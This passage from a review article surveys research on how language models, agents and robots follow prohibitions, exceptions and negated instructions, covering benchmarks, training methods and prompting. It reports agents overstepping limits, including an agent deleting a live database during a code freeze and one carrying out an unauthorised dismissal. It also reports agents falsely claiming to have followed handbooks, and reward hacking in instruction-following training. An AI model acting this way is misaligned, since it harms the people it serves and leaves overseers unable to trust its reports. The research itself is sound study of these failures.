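| 12 | 89% | 54% | 28% |
| 30 | 74% | 21% | 4% |

Errors in different clauses are probably not independent, because one cause can produce several of them. An agent that never opens the order history, for example, will probably get every detail of "the usual" wrong. If an agent handles each of seven clauses correctly in 95% of tasks, it could get all seven right in anywhere from 65% to 95% of tasks. The figure is 65% if no task contains more than one mistake, since the seven error rates of 5% then add up to 35% of tasks, and 95% if all the mistakes fall in the same tasks.

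In practice, mistakes seem to cluster in certain instructions. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025 on 707 instructions for 50 real agents, with an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction. OpenAI's o1-mini satisfied 59.8% of the constraints and got 26.9% of the instructions entirely right. If its mistakes were independent and every instruction had the average number of constraints, it would have got only about 0.2% entirely right. That estimate is too low because instructions with few constraints are much easier to get fully right, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the mistakes were clustered.

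Because errors cluster, fewer tasks fail than the simple calculation suggests, but whole tasks still fail much more often than single clauses. *OctoBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, found that models with high scores on individual checks often failed the whole task.

Prohibitions carry an extra risk in long tasks. An agent can satisfy "add sparkling water" with one tool call, but it has to follow "no peanuts in anything" on every call that adds food. If each of 30 such calls had an independent 1% chance of breaking the prohibition, the agent would follow it in 74% of tasks.

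### Do prohibitions wear off in a long conversation?

An agent may also follow a rule at first and break it later. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested for this in 4,416 trials with 12 models, mostly in April 2026. In each trial, the model helped a software team investigate why a web application had failed. In the second turn (a turn is one user message and the model's reply), it read a policy file with five prohibitions and three requirements. The user then had it continue investigating for a varying number of turns before asking for a detailed summary of the incident. A program checked that summary against all eight rules.

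These are the results for Mistral Large 3, with 30 trials at each length:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 53% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 93% | 77% | 53% |
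| No headings | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| No "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 100% |

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 22 of 30 summaries at turn 5 and in 10 of 30 at turn 16. It still included the incident number every time, so a monitor that checked only for the number would have missed the bullet points.

Compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but compliance with the other three prohibitions stayed at 87% or above. The paper's title is broader than this result, because compliance clearly declined for only two of the five prohibitions, and both concern layouts that models commonly use in technical writing.

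Only four of the 12 models have results for individual rules. Qwen 3.5 397B's compliance with the bullet-point ban fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, but it also left out the required audit tag in more than half of its summaries at every length. Nemotron Super 120B's compliance with the ban fell from 77% at turn 5 to 43% at turn 10, then rose to 63% at turn 25.

Google's Gemma 4 31B was almost unaffected. It broke one rule twice in 363 trials and met every requirement, so a long conversation doesn't always make a model less likely to follow a prohibition. Gamage has not established why this model was almost unaffected.

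For the other eight models, the study reports only how often a summary broke at least one rule. Claude 3 Haiku's rate rose from 23% at turn 5 to 70% at turn 25. GPT-4.1's varied between 3% and 33% with no clear trend. GPT-4o-mini broke a rule in every trial, so its rate could not rise.

### Why did the bullet points return?

Gamage attributes the decline to the model attending less to the policy file as more text accumulates after it. To test this, he repeated the trials with descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, which added roughly 10,000 tokens. At turn 5, the extra text lowered Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50%. From turn 10 onward it made little difference, and at turn 16 compliance was slightly higher with the extra text (43%) than without (33%). If length alone caused the decline, compliance should have been lower with the extra text throughout.

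A padding control supports the same conclusion. Gamage replaced the cloud-tool descriptions with slightly longer descriptions of neutral monitoring tools and tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral text reproduced 38% of the increase in rule-breaking for Gemini and none for Llama, so most of the effect came from the content of the cloud-tool descriptions. However, a statistical analysis across the trials linked failures to the number of tokens. Gamage did not run the control on Mistral, Qwen or Nemotron, the three models whose bullet points the theory is meant to explain.

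Models copying their own earlier replies could explain much of the difference between requirements and prohibitions. A reply that begins with "STATUS:" becomes an example for the next reply, while a reply without bullet points contains nothing obvious to imitate. Violations can also spread by copying, because a bulleted list from turn 10 is still in the conversation at turn 16.

Gamage accepts that copying may contribute but argues that if it were the whole explanation, models would have met the requirements reliably from turn 5. Nemotron didn't, but its results look like what copying would produce if it built up over several turns. Without the extra tools, Nemotron began its summary with "STATUS:" in 57% of trials at turn 5 and in all of them from turn 10. Its use of the incident number rose from 37% to 100% by turn 25. Replacing the earlier replies with ones that obey every rule would help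 separate copying from lost attention, but Gamage leaves that experiment for later.

The strength of each habit probably matters too. Models often use bullet points in technical summaries, but they can easily avoid "however". This would fit Rana's finding that a ban fails more often on a word the model was already likely to write. Gamage didn't measure how often the models used bullet points or "however" without a ban, so his data can't confirm this explanation.

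### From formatting rules to shopping rules

Gamage chose formatting rules because a program can check them exactly. He argues that the rule "never reveal a password" would weaken in the same way, but says nobody has tested this. A model writing a long summary has dozens of chances to use a bullet point, whereas a shopping agent can break a ban on peanuts only when it adds food.

In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product priced above $50. At turn 17, the model recommended Sony headphones at $349. Failures to apply a numerical limit that the model had read many turns earlier made up 63% of the study's failures on logical rules and occurred in five of its seven models.

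Models can also drop requirements. In another example from the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to write every response as a numbered list of exactly three items, and six turns later it answered in a paragraph. Earlier replies that follow this requirement give the model examples to copy, just as they do with "STATUS:", but it still dropped the requirement.

The abstract of Gamage's paper says that repeating the rules restores compliance, but the paper contains no trial in which anyone repeated them. Gamage recommends a reminder at least every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral Large 3. These intervals are based on estimates of when compliance with the bullet-point ban falls below 50%, which is late for a rule that matters, since the agent breaks it half the time by then. A reminder would also leave earlier violations in the conversation for the model to copy.

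### Customer service with a rulebook

In real tasks, an agent has to combine rules with what it learns along the way. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that helped simulated customers with shop orders and flights under a written policy. Software then compared the final database with the single correct result. In one task, a customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent may not modify the ticket because it is basic economy, but it may cancel the ticket and book a new one because the customer booked less than 24 hours ago.

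GPT-4o was the best of the 12 models tested, completing 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read 36 of its failed retail runs and attributed a quarter of them to misapplying the rules. In one of these, GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and then could not exchange the other, because the policy allows only one exchange per order. The agent has to get the full list of items before making the exchange.

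In another 19% of the failures, the agent left part of the request undone. One customer wanted to correct the address on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. In a request with an exclusion or a substitution, the same error would leave some items unchanged.

The researchers removed the policy to find out how much the agents relied on it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on airline tasks but only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so an agent can do fairly well without reading them. A good retail score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would obey a rule it could not have guessed, such as a user's ban on an ingredient.

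GPT-4o was often successful but inconsistent. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25% of the retail tasks. This is still far above the 2% expected if every attempt had the same independent 61% chance of success, so some tasks were reliably easier than others.

These scores are now out of date. Sierra, which created the benchmark, reports that leading models routinely pass 80% of its customer service tasks. It has also corrected many of the original tasks, whose errors may have lowered some of the early scores.

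Newer versions are harder. On τ-Knowledge, where the agent must first find the relevant rules in a collection of documents, Sierra's best result in March 2026 was 25.5%, from GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. Even when the agent received the right documents at the start, the best score was only about 40%, so difficulty finding the rules explains only some of the failures.

### Failures without an error message

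An agent can often take a forbidden action without getting an error. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In 78% of the model's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. The simulated airline's software will cancel any existing reservation, even if the policy forbids it, so the agent has to apply the policy itself.

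Reddy and colleagues also added software checks that could block a database change before it happened. With GPT-5.2, the checks blocked at least one change in 43 of 250 runs. This suggests that a much stronger model still attempts forbidden changes, although some of the blocks may have been false alarms. With GPT-4o-mini, 95% of the blocks by one of the checks were wrong.

Comparing the final database with the correct one catches most of these errors but can miss a forbidden step. The τ-bench policy tells agents to get a customer's confirmation before returning an item. If an agent returns the right item without asking, the final database is still correct, so the run counts as a success. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

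### Conditions and forbidden tools

The models that Qi and colleagues tested did especially poorly on rules with conditions, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword *paper*".

| Model | Plain constraints followed | Conditional constraints followed |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 60% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 37% |

A model can fail a conditional rule by misjudging the condition or by being unable to do what the rule requires. To separate the two, the researchers removed the conditions from the rules that four models had failed, so that the rules always applied. The models then followed more than 30% of them, which suggests that they had misjudged the condition in those cases.

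AgentIF scores a conditional rule only when its condition is met, so it doesn't detect when a model follows a rule that doesn't apply. This scoring would miss GPT-5.5's most common mistake with exceptions in SafePyramid, which was applying an exception whose condition had not been met.

Qi and colleagues also examined 50 tool errors from each of the four models. The most common errors were using a tool the instructions prohibited and failing to use one they required. Models that reason before answering left out required tools more often, possibly because they relied on internal knowledge instead of looking up the information.

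These models are all old now. ComplexConstraints, a newer test on the same leaderboard as Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, uses rules that depend on one another and apply only under certain conditions. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, 70.8%, so conditional rules still cause problems for recent models.

### Following a company handbook

Panavas and colleagues built 65 tasks in which an agent works for a fictional company and has access to its files, email, chat and calendar. The requests are short and ordinary, such as handling the day's unread emails. The rules are in a handbook of 20 to 124 pages. In some tasks, the right response is to stop and notify someone. An average run takes about 30 tool calls.

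Of the 824 programmatic checks on the end state, 592 test whether the agent did what the handbook requires, and 232 test whether it avoided what the handbook forbids. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews for three departing employees. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, and the agent must not send any emails or alter the employees' records.

Claude Fable 5 had the best result in July 2026, passing every check in 36.2% of runs, compared with 23.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 21.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On a later leaderboard from Surge AI, where the researchers work, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 52.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 47.1%. Agents are improving quickly at this, but the best one still fails at least one check in nearly half of its runs.

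Many failed runs failed only one check. Allowing one failed check raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. If mistakes were independent, the score would have risen further, to about 57%, because a score of 21.9% with an average of 12.7 checks per task would mean that each check passes about 88.7% of the time. This estimate is rough, because the number of checks varies widely between tasks, but it suggests that failures cluster in the same runs here too. GPT-5.5's score rose to only about 32% from almost the same starting point, so its failed runs more often failed several checks.

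One wrong decision can easily lead to several wrong actions. In a task that Surge AI describes, a university's handbook forbids starting an involuntary dismissal without written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who is not one of them emails an order to dismiss an employee immediately. In all three runs that Surge AI describes, GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal. Among other steps, it filed a ticket, had the employee's access revoked and announced the departure to colleagues. In one run, it searched for the authorization, found none and still went ahead.

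This rule prohibits dismissal, with an exception if one of two people approves. GPT-5.5 had found the rule and checked the exception, so it went wrong after it had the result of the check and before it acted. In another run, Claude Opus 4.8 lost track of a fact it had already looked up. The handbook required a manager to approve expenses above $5,000, and a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. The model looked up his profile, but then mistook him for the finance controller in its reasoning and cleared the expense.

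Panavas and colleagues don't report how often agents failed each type of check, so we can't tell from their benchmark whether agents break prohibitions more often than they neglect requirements. Comparing the two failure rates could also mislead, because an agent that does nothing avoids most forbidden actions. In the exit-interview task, such an agent would pass four of the five checks on forbidden outcomes. τ-bench and AgentIF don't score negated instructions or exception clauses separately either. All three benchmarks show that agents break rules in long tasks, but none of them measures what share of those failures is caused by negations or exceptions.

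### When the agent reports that it complied

In nearly every failed run that Panavas and colleagues examined, the agent ended by confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. In some of these runs, it cited the sections it had broken. The researchers give no exact count.

In one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash handled a request to an insurer for a patient's treatment. The handbook forbade submitting laboratory results more than six months old, and the results in the file were one day too old. The file's name included the date, but the model sent the request without opening the file and reported that it had processed the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

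A false report like this gives the user little reason to check the work. How closely the user supervises an agent also affects whether it breaks a rule. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave four models long tasks that they could finish only by violating a documented constraint. Greater persistence, or a stronger tendency to keep working until the task is complete, raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the simulated user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust in the agent. It returned to roughly its original level when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next.

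Most tasks don't force an agent to choose between finishing and obeying, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests. But an unavailable item can force that choice. If a user writes "only the cream tumbler" and the store has only pink ones, the agent can't complete an order without breaking the restriction.

### A database deleted during a code freeze

The best-known case outside a benchmark happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He reported that the agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze, when he had told it to make no changes. The agent also told him he could not recover the data, but he did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

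The case shows that a deployed agent can take a destructive action after being clearly told not to change anything, and can then give a wrong account of the damage. We can't tell from it how often this happens, because nobody has counted the times agents respected a code freeze, and news outlets don't report those cases.

This case also doesn't show why the agent disobeyed. The instruction may have lost influence as the conversation grew, which Gamage's theory would predict, or the agent may have treated its command as a harmless exception to the freeze. The agent's later explanation is poor evidence, because a model can write a plausible reason without any record of what caused its earlier output.

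The size of the loss also depended on the agent's permission to delete live data and on a working backup, which later limited the damage. Separating the development database from the live one would keep customers' data intact if an agent made the same mistake in development, but it would not make the agent any better at obeying a freeze.

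## Which training methods reduce the errors?

Fine-tuning can remove most negation errors when the test resembles the training examples. In one October 2026 study, Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer to 42% of negated questions before fine-tuning and 3% afterwards. In another study from the same month, fine-tuning raised a robot's success rate on negated commands from 12.4% to 88.8%. Neither study tested forms of negation absent from the training examples. Some other training methods have made models follow a constraint but do worse on the rest of the request.

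### Larger corrections for confident answers

Yoon and colleagues designed their training method around the finding that "not" often lowers the original answer's score by too little to overturn it, especially when the model was confident. Their method, Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), doesn't specify which alternative the model should give. It exaggerates the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits, then trains the model to reproduce the exaggerated version:

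1. A frozen copy of the model scores every possible first token of the answer. Call a token's score z(w) for the original question and z′(w) for the negated one.
2. The target score for each token is z(w) + β(z′(w) − z(w)). With β = 1, the target is what the model already does under negation. A larger β extends the change in the same direction.
3. ALiT picks the smallest β, starting from 1, that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by a required margin. The margin equals the lead that the original answer had over its closest rival before the negation.

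Take the earlier example, in which "not" lowers "Madrid" by 3 logits relative to "Paris", and suppose these are the only two possible answers:

| | Less confident model | More confident model |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "Madrid" in the original question | 2 | 5 |
| Lead of "Madrid" after "not", before training | −1 | 2 |
| Target lead of "Madrid" after "not" | −2 | −5 |
| β | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Probability of "Paris" after "not", before training | 73% | 12% |
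| Target probability of "Paris" after "not" | 88% | 99% |

For the less confident model, training only reinforces "Paris". The more confident model's target requires a shift of 10 logits instead of 3, so a fixed shift of 4 would be enough for the less confident model but would leave "Madrid" ahead in the more confident one.

ALiT can do little where "not" has almost no effect on the scores. It caps β at 20, and if the existing change can't be used to reach the margin, it uses the model's current output as the target. The method therefore relies on models usually responding to "not" in the right direction, as measurements of their internal activity suggest they do.

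The training minimizes a loss with two parts:

loss = D(p_new, p_target) + 4 · D(p_old, p_new)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The first part compares the model with the target on the negated question. The second compares the model with its earlier version on the original question, which discourages changes to ordinary answers.

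### ALiT against three standard methods

Yoon and colleagues used ALiT to train Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs of questions from PopQA, one of the six benchmarks in their study. They also trained it on the same pairs with three standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to give a particular alternative, taken from another question of the same kind. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the original answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches the model to prefer the alternative over the original answer. All three methods protected ordinary answers in the same way as ALiT.

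These are the results on the five benchmarks that the training did not use:

| Training | Answers repeated under negation | New answers of the right kind | Share of the most common answer | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 97% | 20% | 78.04 |
| ALiT | 15% | 98% | 24% | 77.68 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13% | 99% | 61% | 76.98 |
| Unlikelihood | 11% | 58% | 16% | 77.95 |
| DPO | 1% | 53% | 16% | 77.36 |

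DPO almost eliminated repeated answers, but nearly half of the new ones were of the wrong kind, such as something other than a city when the request was for a city. Supervised fine-tuning looks slightly better than ALiT in the first two columns, but the fine-tuned model often gives the same few answers. On PopQA, the most common answer in each category made up 92% of its predictions on average.

Supervised fine-tuning made the model worse at avoiding a forbidden answer when that answer was also its favorite. It changed its answer 19% of the time, down from 34%. ALiT raised the rate to 40% in these cases, and to 67% when the favorite and forbidden answers differed. Both figures are below ALiT's overall rate of 85%, so the comparison probably uses different questions or a different weighting, and the size of ALiT's advantage is uncertain.

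Accuracy on the original questions stayed close to 37% with every method. General ability, measured as the average of four standard tests, fell by at most about one point. Yoon and colleagues conclude that ALiT harms general ability less than the standard methods do, but unlikelihood training harmed it even less.

The gain carried over to new tasks, including questions about pictures, although the training questions contained only text. But the training and test questions used the same four negative expressions, so the results don't cover "except", "avoid" or direct commands. Yoon and colleagues also trained only one model.

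The tests for over-applying negation also have a gap. They show that ALiT doesn't change answers to questions without a "not", but every "not" in the training data changes the correct answer. A model that learned to switch answers whenever the word appears would do well on all of these tests, but it might fail on "I'm not from Spain. What is its capital?", where the answer is still Madrid.

### A robot that put the wrong bowl in the microwave

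Robots can fail on negated commands even when they have the physical skills to carry them out. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written command and produce a robot's movements. They trained one such model, π0.5, on 500 recordings of a robot arm carrying out ordinary household commands. It then succeeded in 91.6% of trials with ordinary commands but 12.4% with negated ones.

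They then added their own training method, NegaAlign:

| Negated command | Successes before NegaAlign | Successes after NegaAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave a bowl, except the steel one | 0 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Put everything away except the diamond | 1 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Put the clothes in the basket, but not the socks | 4 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Plate meat and vegetables without mixing them | 9 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
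| Hand over some tableware, but not the knife | 17 of 50 | 37 of 50 |

If the robot had ignored the exclusion and picked a bowl at random, it would have chosen the ceramic one about half the time. Its score of 0 out of 50 suggests that naming the steel bowl made the robot more likely to pick it, much as naming an unwanted subject in a search query brings up results about that subject.

### Training without negated demonstrations

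Recording a robot as it obeys negated commands is slow and expensive. NegaAlign instead reuses the recordings of ordinary commands. For each negated command, a person writes down an ordinary command that satisfies it ("Put the ceramic bowl into the microwave") and one that breaks it ("Put the stainless-steel bowl into the microwave"). Training then works as follows:

1. Take an image from a recording in which the robot microwaves the ceramic bowl.
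2. Give a frozen copy of the model this image with the ceramic command, then with the steel command. The parts of the image that the model represents differently in the two cases are mostly the relevant objects.
3. Give the same image and the negated command to a copy with small extra layers. Train these layers so that the model represents the command, and those parts of the image, as it did for the ceramic command.
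4. Train a gate that switches the extra layers on for negated commands and off for ordinary ones.

The part of the model that generates movements never runs during this training, and the extra layers have only 11.6 million parameters, compared with 3.7 billion in the whole model.

Training needs to change how the model represents the image as well as the command. Li and colleagues found that the robot's actions hardly changed when they stopped the movement generator from reading the command directly. But when they stopped the command from influencing the image representation, the model produced nearly the same actions for permitted and excluded objects. In simulation, the success rate on negated commands was 88% with the image part of the training and 21% without it.

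The gate keeps the model from applying negation to commands that contain none. In one experiment, researchers replaced the gated layers with layers that altered every command. Success on negated commands stayed high, at 87%, but success on ordinary commands fell from 93% to 41%. Testing only negated commands would not have revealed this drop.

### Is it as good as showing the robot what to do?

Li and colleagues also trained three models on 800 simulated demonstrations of negated commands in addition to the ordinary ones. This table compares success on negated commands in the simulation:

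| Model | Ordinary demonstrations only | With NegaAlign | With negated demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 1% | 58% | 69% |
| π0 | 15% | 63% | 71% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 88% | 89% |

NegaAlign worked almost as well as the demonstrations for π0.5 but fell 8 to 11 percentage points short for the other two models. It took 4.6 hours for π0.5, compared with 180 hours for the demonstrations, but the 4.6 hours appears to exclude the ordinary training that NegaAlign builds on.

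In another test, a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-2B, rewrote each command before π0.5 received it. Success on negated commands was 56%, and success on ordinary commands fell from 93% to 72%. The rewriting sometimes dropped the exclusion, for example by turning "place any food except the chips on the plate" into "place any food on the plate". A larger model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

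NegaAlign was tested on the same commands it was trained on, 13 in the simulation and five on the real robot, which is the main weakness of the evidence for it. The extra layers may have learned little more than to match each sentence to an action, such as handing over the spoon. A better test would use new sentences, such as "anything but the knife", or new objects.

Li and colleagues checked whether the robot would still carry out the excluded action when someone asked for it. After NegaAlign, it handed over the knife in 21 of 25 trials (19 before) and microwaved the steel bowl in 23 (25 before). The command to mix meat and vegetables had the largest drop, from 24 to 19, but this could be chance with so few trials.

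### The pink elephant problem

An earlier method worked on prohibitions that were new to the model. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) studied chatbots that must avoid one subject (the "pink elephant") and discuss another instead, in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*. In their example, a chatbot for applicants to British universities must not bring up American ones.

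"Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback" trains a chatbot to avoid a subject it has been told not to mention. Other language models generated 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot eventually mentions the forbidden subject. A model then criticized the final reply and rewrote it without the mention. Each original reply and its revision became a training pair for direct preference optimization (DPO). Usually a person or model ranks several replies to create such pairs, but this method skips the ranking and always treats the revision as the preferred reply.

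The researchers tested the models on pairs of subjects that did not appear in training:

| Model | Mentions the subject with no ban | Mentions it despite a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B, after training | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The ban had no effect on OpenHermes 13B before training, but afterward the model performed about as well as GPT-4, then a leading model. It still mentioned the subject 34% of the time when nothing forbade it, so it had not learned to avoid these subjects in general. Its score on a test of conversation fell from 6.28 to 6.09 out of 10, while a smaller OpenHermes model improved slightly on the same test.

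This is good evidence that a model can learn to obey a type of prohibition, not just a list of forbidden subjects. But each ban covered one subject and came with an approved alternative. Castricato and colleagues left bans on whole categories, or on two subjects at once, for future work, and a request like "no nuts or dairy" involves both.

Some newer models avoid forbidden words fairly well without special training. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had models play Taboo, a game in which the player describes a word without using certain related words. With reasoning off, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B avoided the forbidden words in 25% of its descriptions when it wasn't told about the ban and in 72% when it was. With reasoning on, it no longer wrote the exact forbidden words, but it sometimes used other forms of them.

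### Rewarding what a program can check

A program can easily check whether a reply contains a forbidden word, so developers can train a model on such instructions without writing example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a request, the program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, applied this to requests with up to six added constraints. Most of the constraints were requirements, such as using a word a certain number of times. A few were prohibitions, including bans on a particular word, on full stops and on exclamation marks. These are the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model:

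| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, with constraint types used in training | 81% | 92% |
| IFEval's keyword constraints, both required and forbidden words | 79% | 95% |
| IFBench, with 58 new constraint types | 26% | 45% |
| AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality | 34 | 21 |

The improvement on IFBench shows that some of the gain carries over to new constraints, but not equally to all of them. The IFEval score fell the most when the researchers left keyword or length constraints out of the training, while leaving out rules about formats or capital letters made little difference. A model may therefore need practice with forbidden words in particular.

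Pyatkin and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with DPO, using the same requests and checks. Reinforcement learning scored much higher on IFEval (90% against 80%) but only slightly higher on the new constraints in IFBench (31% against 29%).

A simple program cannot check many user constraints. *VerIF* (2025) adds a reasoning model that judges those constraints during training, and reports good transfer to unseen constraint types. None of these studies gives separate results for prohibitions, exceptions or substitutions. Rana notes that research on instruction following has mostly studied instructions that tell models what to do.

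### When the model satisfies only the constraint

The fall in AlpacaEval scores is a sign of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which the trained model was asked to solve a math problem about a flower shop and include certain words in its reply. It filled the reply with those words and never solved the problem.

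Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, found similar behavior in much stronger models. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a good explanation when a request had no added constraint. When the same request also called for exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and the scoring program gave it full marks.

The researchers start from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a reply y,

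p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) · p(y | x).

The program's reward measures whether the reply meets the constraint, but not how likely the reply would be as an answer to the request without the constraint. Adding that likelihood directly to the reward favored repetitive text, which is easy to predict. The average reply from Qwen3 1.7B grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality fell.

Their method, CaLIF, sets limits instead. Before training, the model answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. These two replies normally give a lower and an upper limit for the average likelihood per token. If a new reply passes at least one check, its reward depends on where it falls:

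- Below the lower limit, it earns only the program's reward.
- Between the limits, it earns that reward plus a bonus of 0.1.
- Above the upper limit, it earns nothing.

On average across five small-model setups, the results on IFBench were:

| Training | Constraints satisfied | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4.5 |
| Program's reward only | 45% | 3.0 |
| CaLIF | 35% | 4.6 |

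CaLIF protected answer quality but kept less than half of the gain in compliance. It also improved 40 of 45 scores on three broader tests of instruction following, while the program's reward alone improved 14 of them. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

None of these studies trained an agent on food orders, but the same problem could arise there. An agent rewarded only for keeping peanuts out of the cart might leave someone without a lunch, so the reward would also have to check that everyone gets one.

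### Will the gains survive a change of wording?

Small changes in wording can matter as much as training. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) tested instructions about exact counts in several logically related forms. One version with "avoid" lowered compliance by 20.5 percentage points compared with the positive version, but another "avoid" version made little difference. Moving the target later in the positive version lowered compliance by 18.2 points, so negative wording can't fully explain the errors. A training method tested with only one sentence pattern could easily look better or worse than it is.

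Training on more varied examples might reduce these errors. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used a language model to generate examples with many types of negation and trained embedding models on them. The embedding models did much better on negation tests and kept their general abilities. A language model trained on the same examples also improved, but became slightly worse at mathematics. Training on a narrower set can harm other abilities more. Weller and colleagues found that search models trained on NevIR became noticeably worse at ordinary searches.

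In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation*, Rezaei and Blanco (2025) propose training on tasks that need no human labels, such as predicting whether the next sentence will contain a negation. They intend the method for smaller models and acknowledge that the largest ones may already handle negation better.

Adding negated statements to the training text can teach a model the opposite of what they say. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, and the models came to treat the claim as true. Their finding concerns facts, not commands, but it gives developers a reason to test what a model has learned from a document that lists false claims or forbidden actions.

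### Would larger models benefit as much?

The evidence that ALiT, NegaAlign, Direct Principle Feedback and CaLIF work comes only from models with at most 13 billion parameters. Larger models may have fewer errors left to remove. In 2024, GPT-4 already obeyed the pink elephant bans about as well as the specially trained model. But Claude Sonnet 5's repeated answers in 2026 leave room for improvement on at least some tasks. Outside researchers can't apply ALiT to a closed model like Claude Sonnet 5, because the method requires the model's full logits and the ability to change its parameters.

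## Which prompts and checks catch the errors?

Checks that run outside the model are more reliable than changes to its instructions, if they are written correctly. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested software that blocks any tool call that would break a rule. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed an airline's rules in 70% of tasks without the software and 100% with it. It still failed more than half of the tasks, because a booking can follow every rule and still not be the one the customer wanted.

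### Saying what to do instead

The easiest remedy is to reword the request. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do. Its example replaces "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. OpenAI gives similar advice. One of Anthropic's own sample prompts doesn't follow the advice strictly, since it describes the wanted prose and then adds "DO NOT use ordered lists".

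Rewriting "no peanuts" as "choose only dishes labelled peanut-free" keeps the meaning. Rewriting it as "order the vegetable curry" probably makes it easier to follow, but takes away a choice the user may have wanted to leave open.

Evidence from coding agents partly supports the advice. *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026) compared ways of writing rules in AGENTS.md, a file that tells agents how to work on a software project. Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b followed prohibitions significantly less often than direct instructions. Claude Opus 5 followed 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones, so turning a "don't" into an "if" may not help. Adding a reason, which Anthropic recommends, made no difference for Opus 5 (77.2%). Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time, whatever the style.

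*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* found larger effects when models had to use a keyword exactly once. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini, did so 77.4% of the time with a positive instruction, 55.3% with a prohibition and 44.3% with "avoid". With "avoid", models usually left the keyword out, as if the user had banned it. But "avoid" did best when the models had to produce data in a strict JSON format (20.6%, against 13.1% for the positive version). These tests also reword a requirement as a prohibition, whereas a user with a peanut allergy starts with a prohibition and would need to reword it as a requirement.

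*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a document-writing system in which an open model kept copying sample text into its answers. Rewording prohibitions never worked, but labelling the samples as a shape to imitate cut the copying from 13 cases to none. This is only one deployment, and a strong default may persist whatever the wording. In *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026), models followed coding constraints at least 99% of the time when the constraints matched their defaults. Compliance was 9.3 percentage points lower when the constraints went against those defaults, whichever notation the researchers used.

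### Warnings and expert roles

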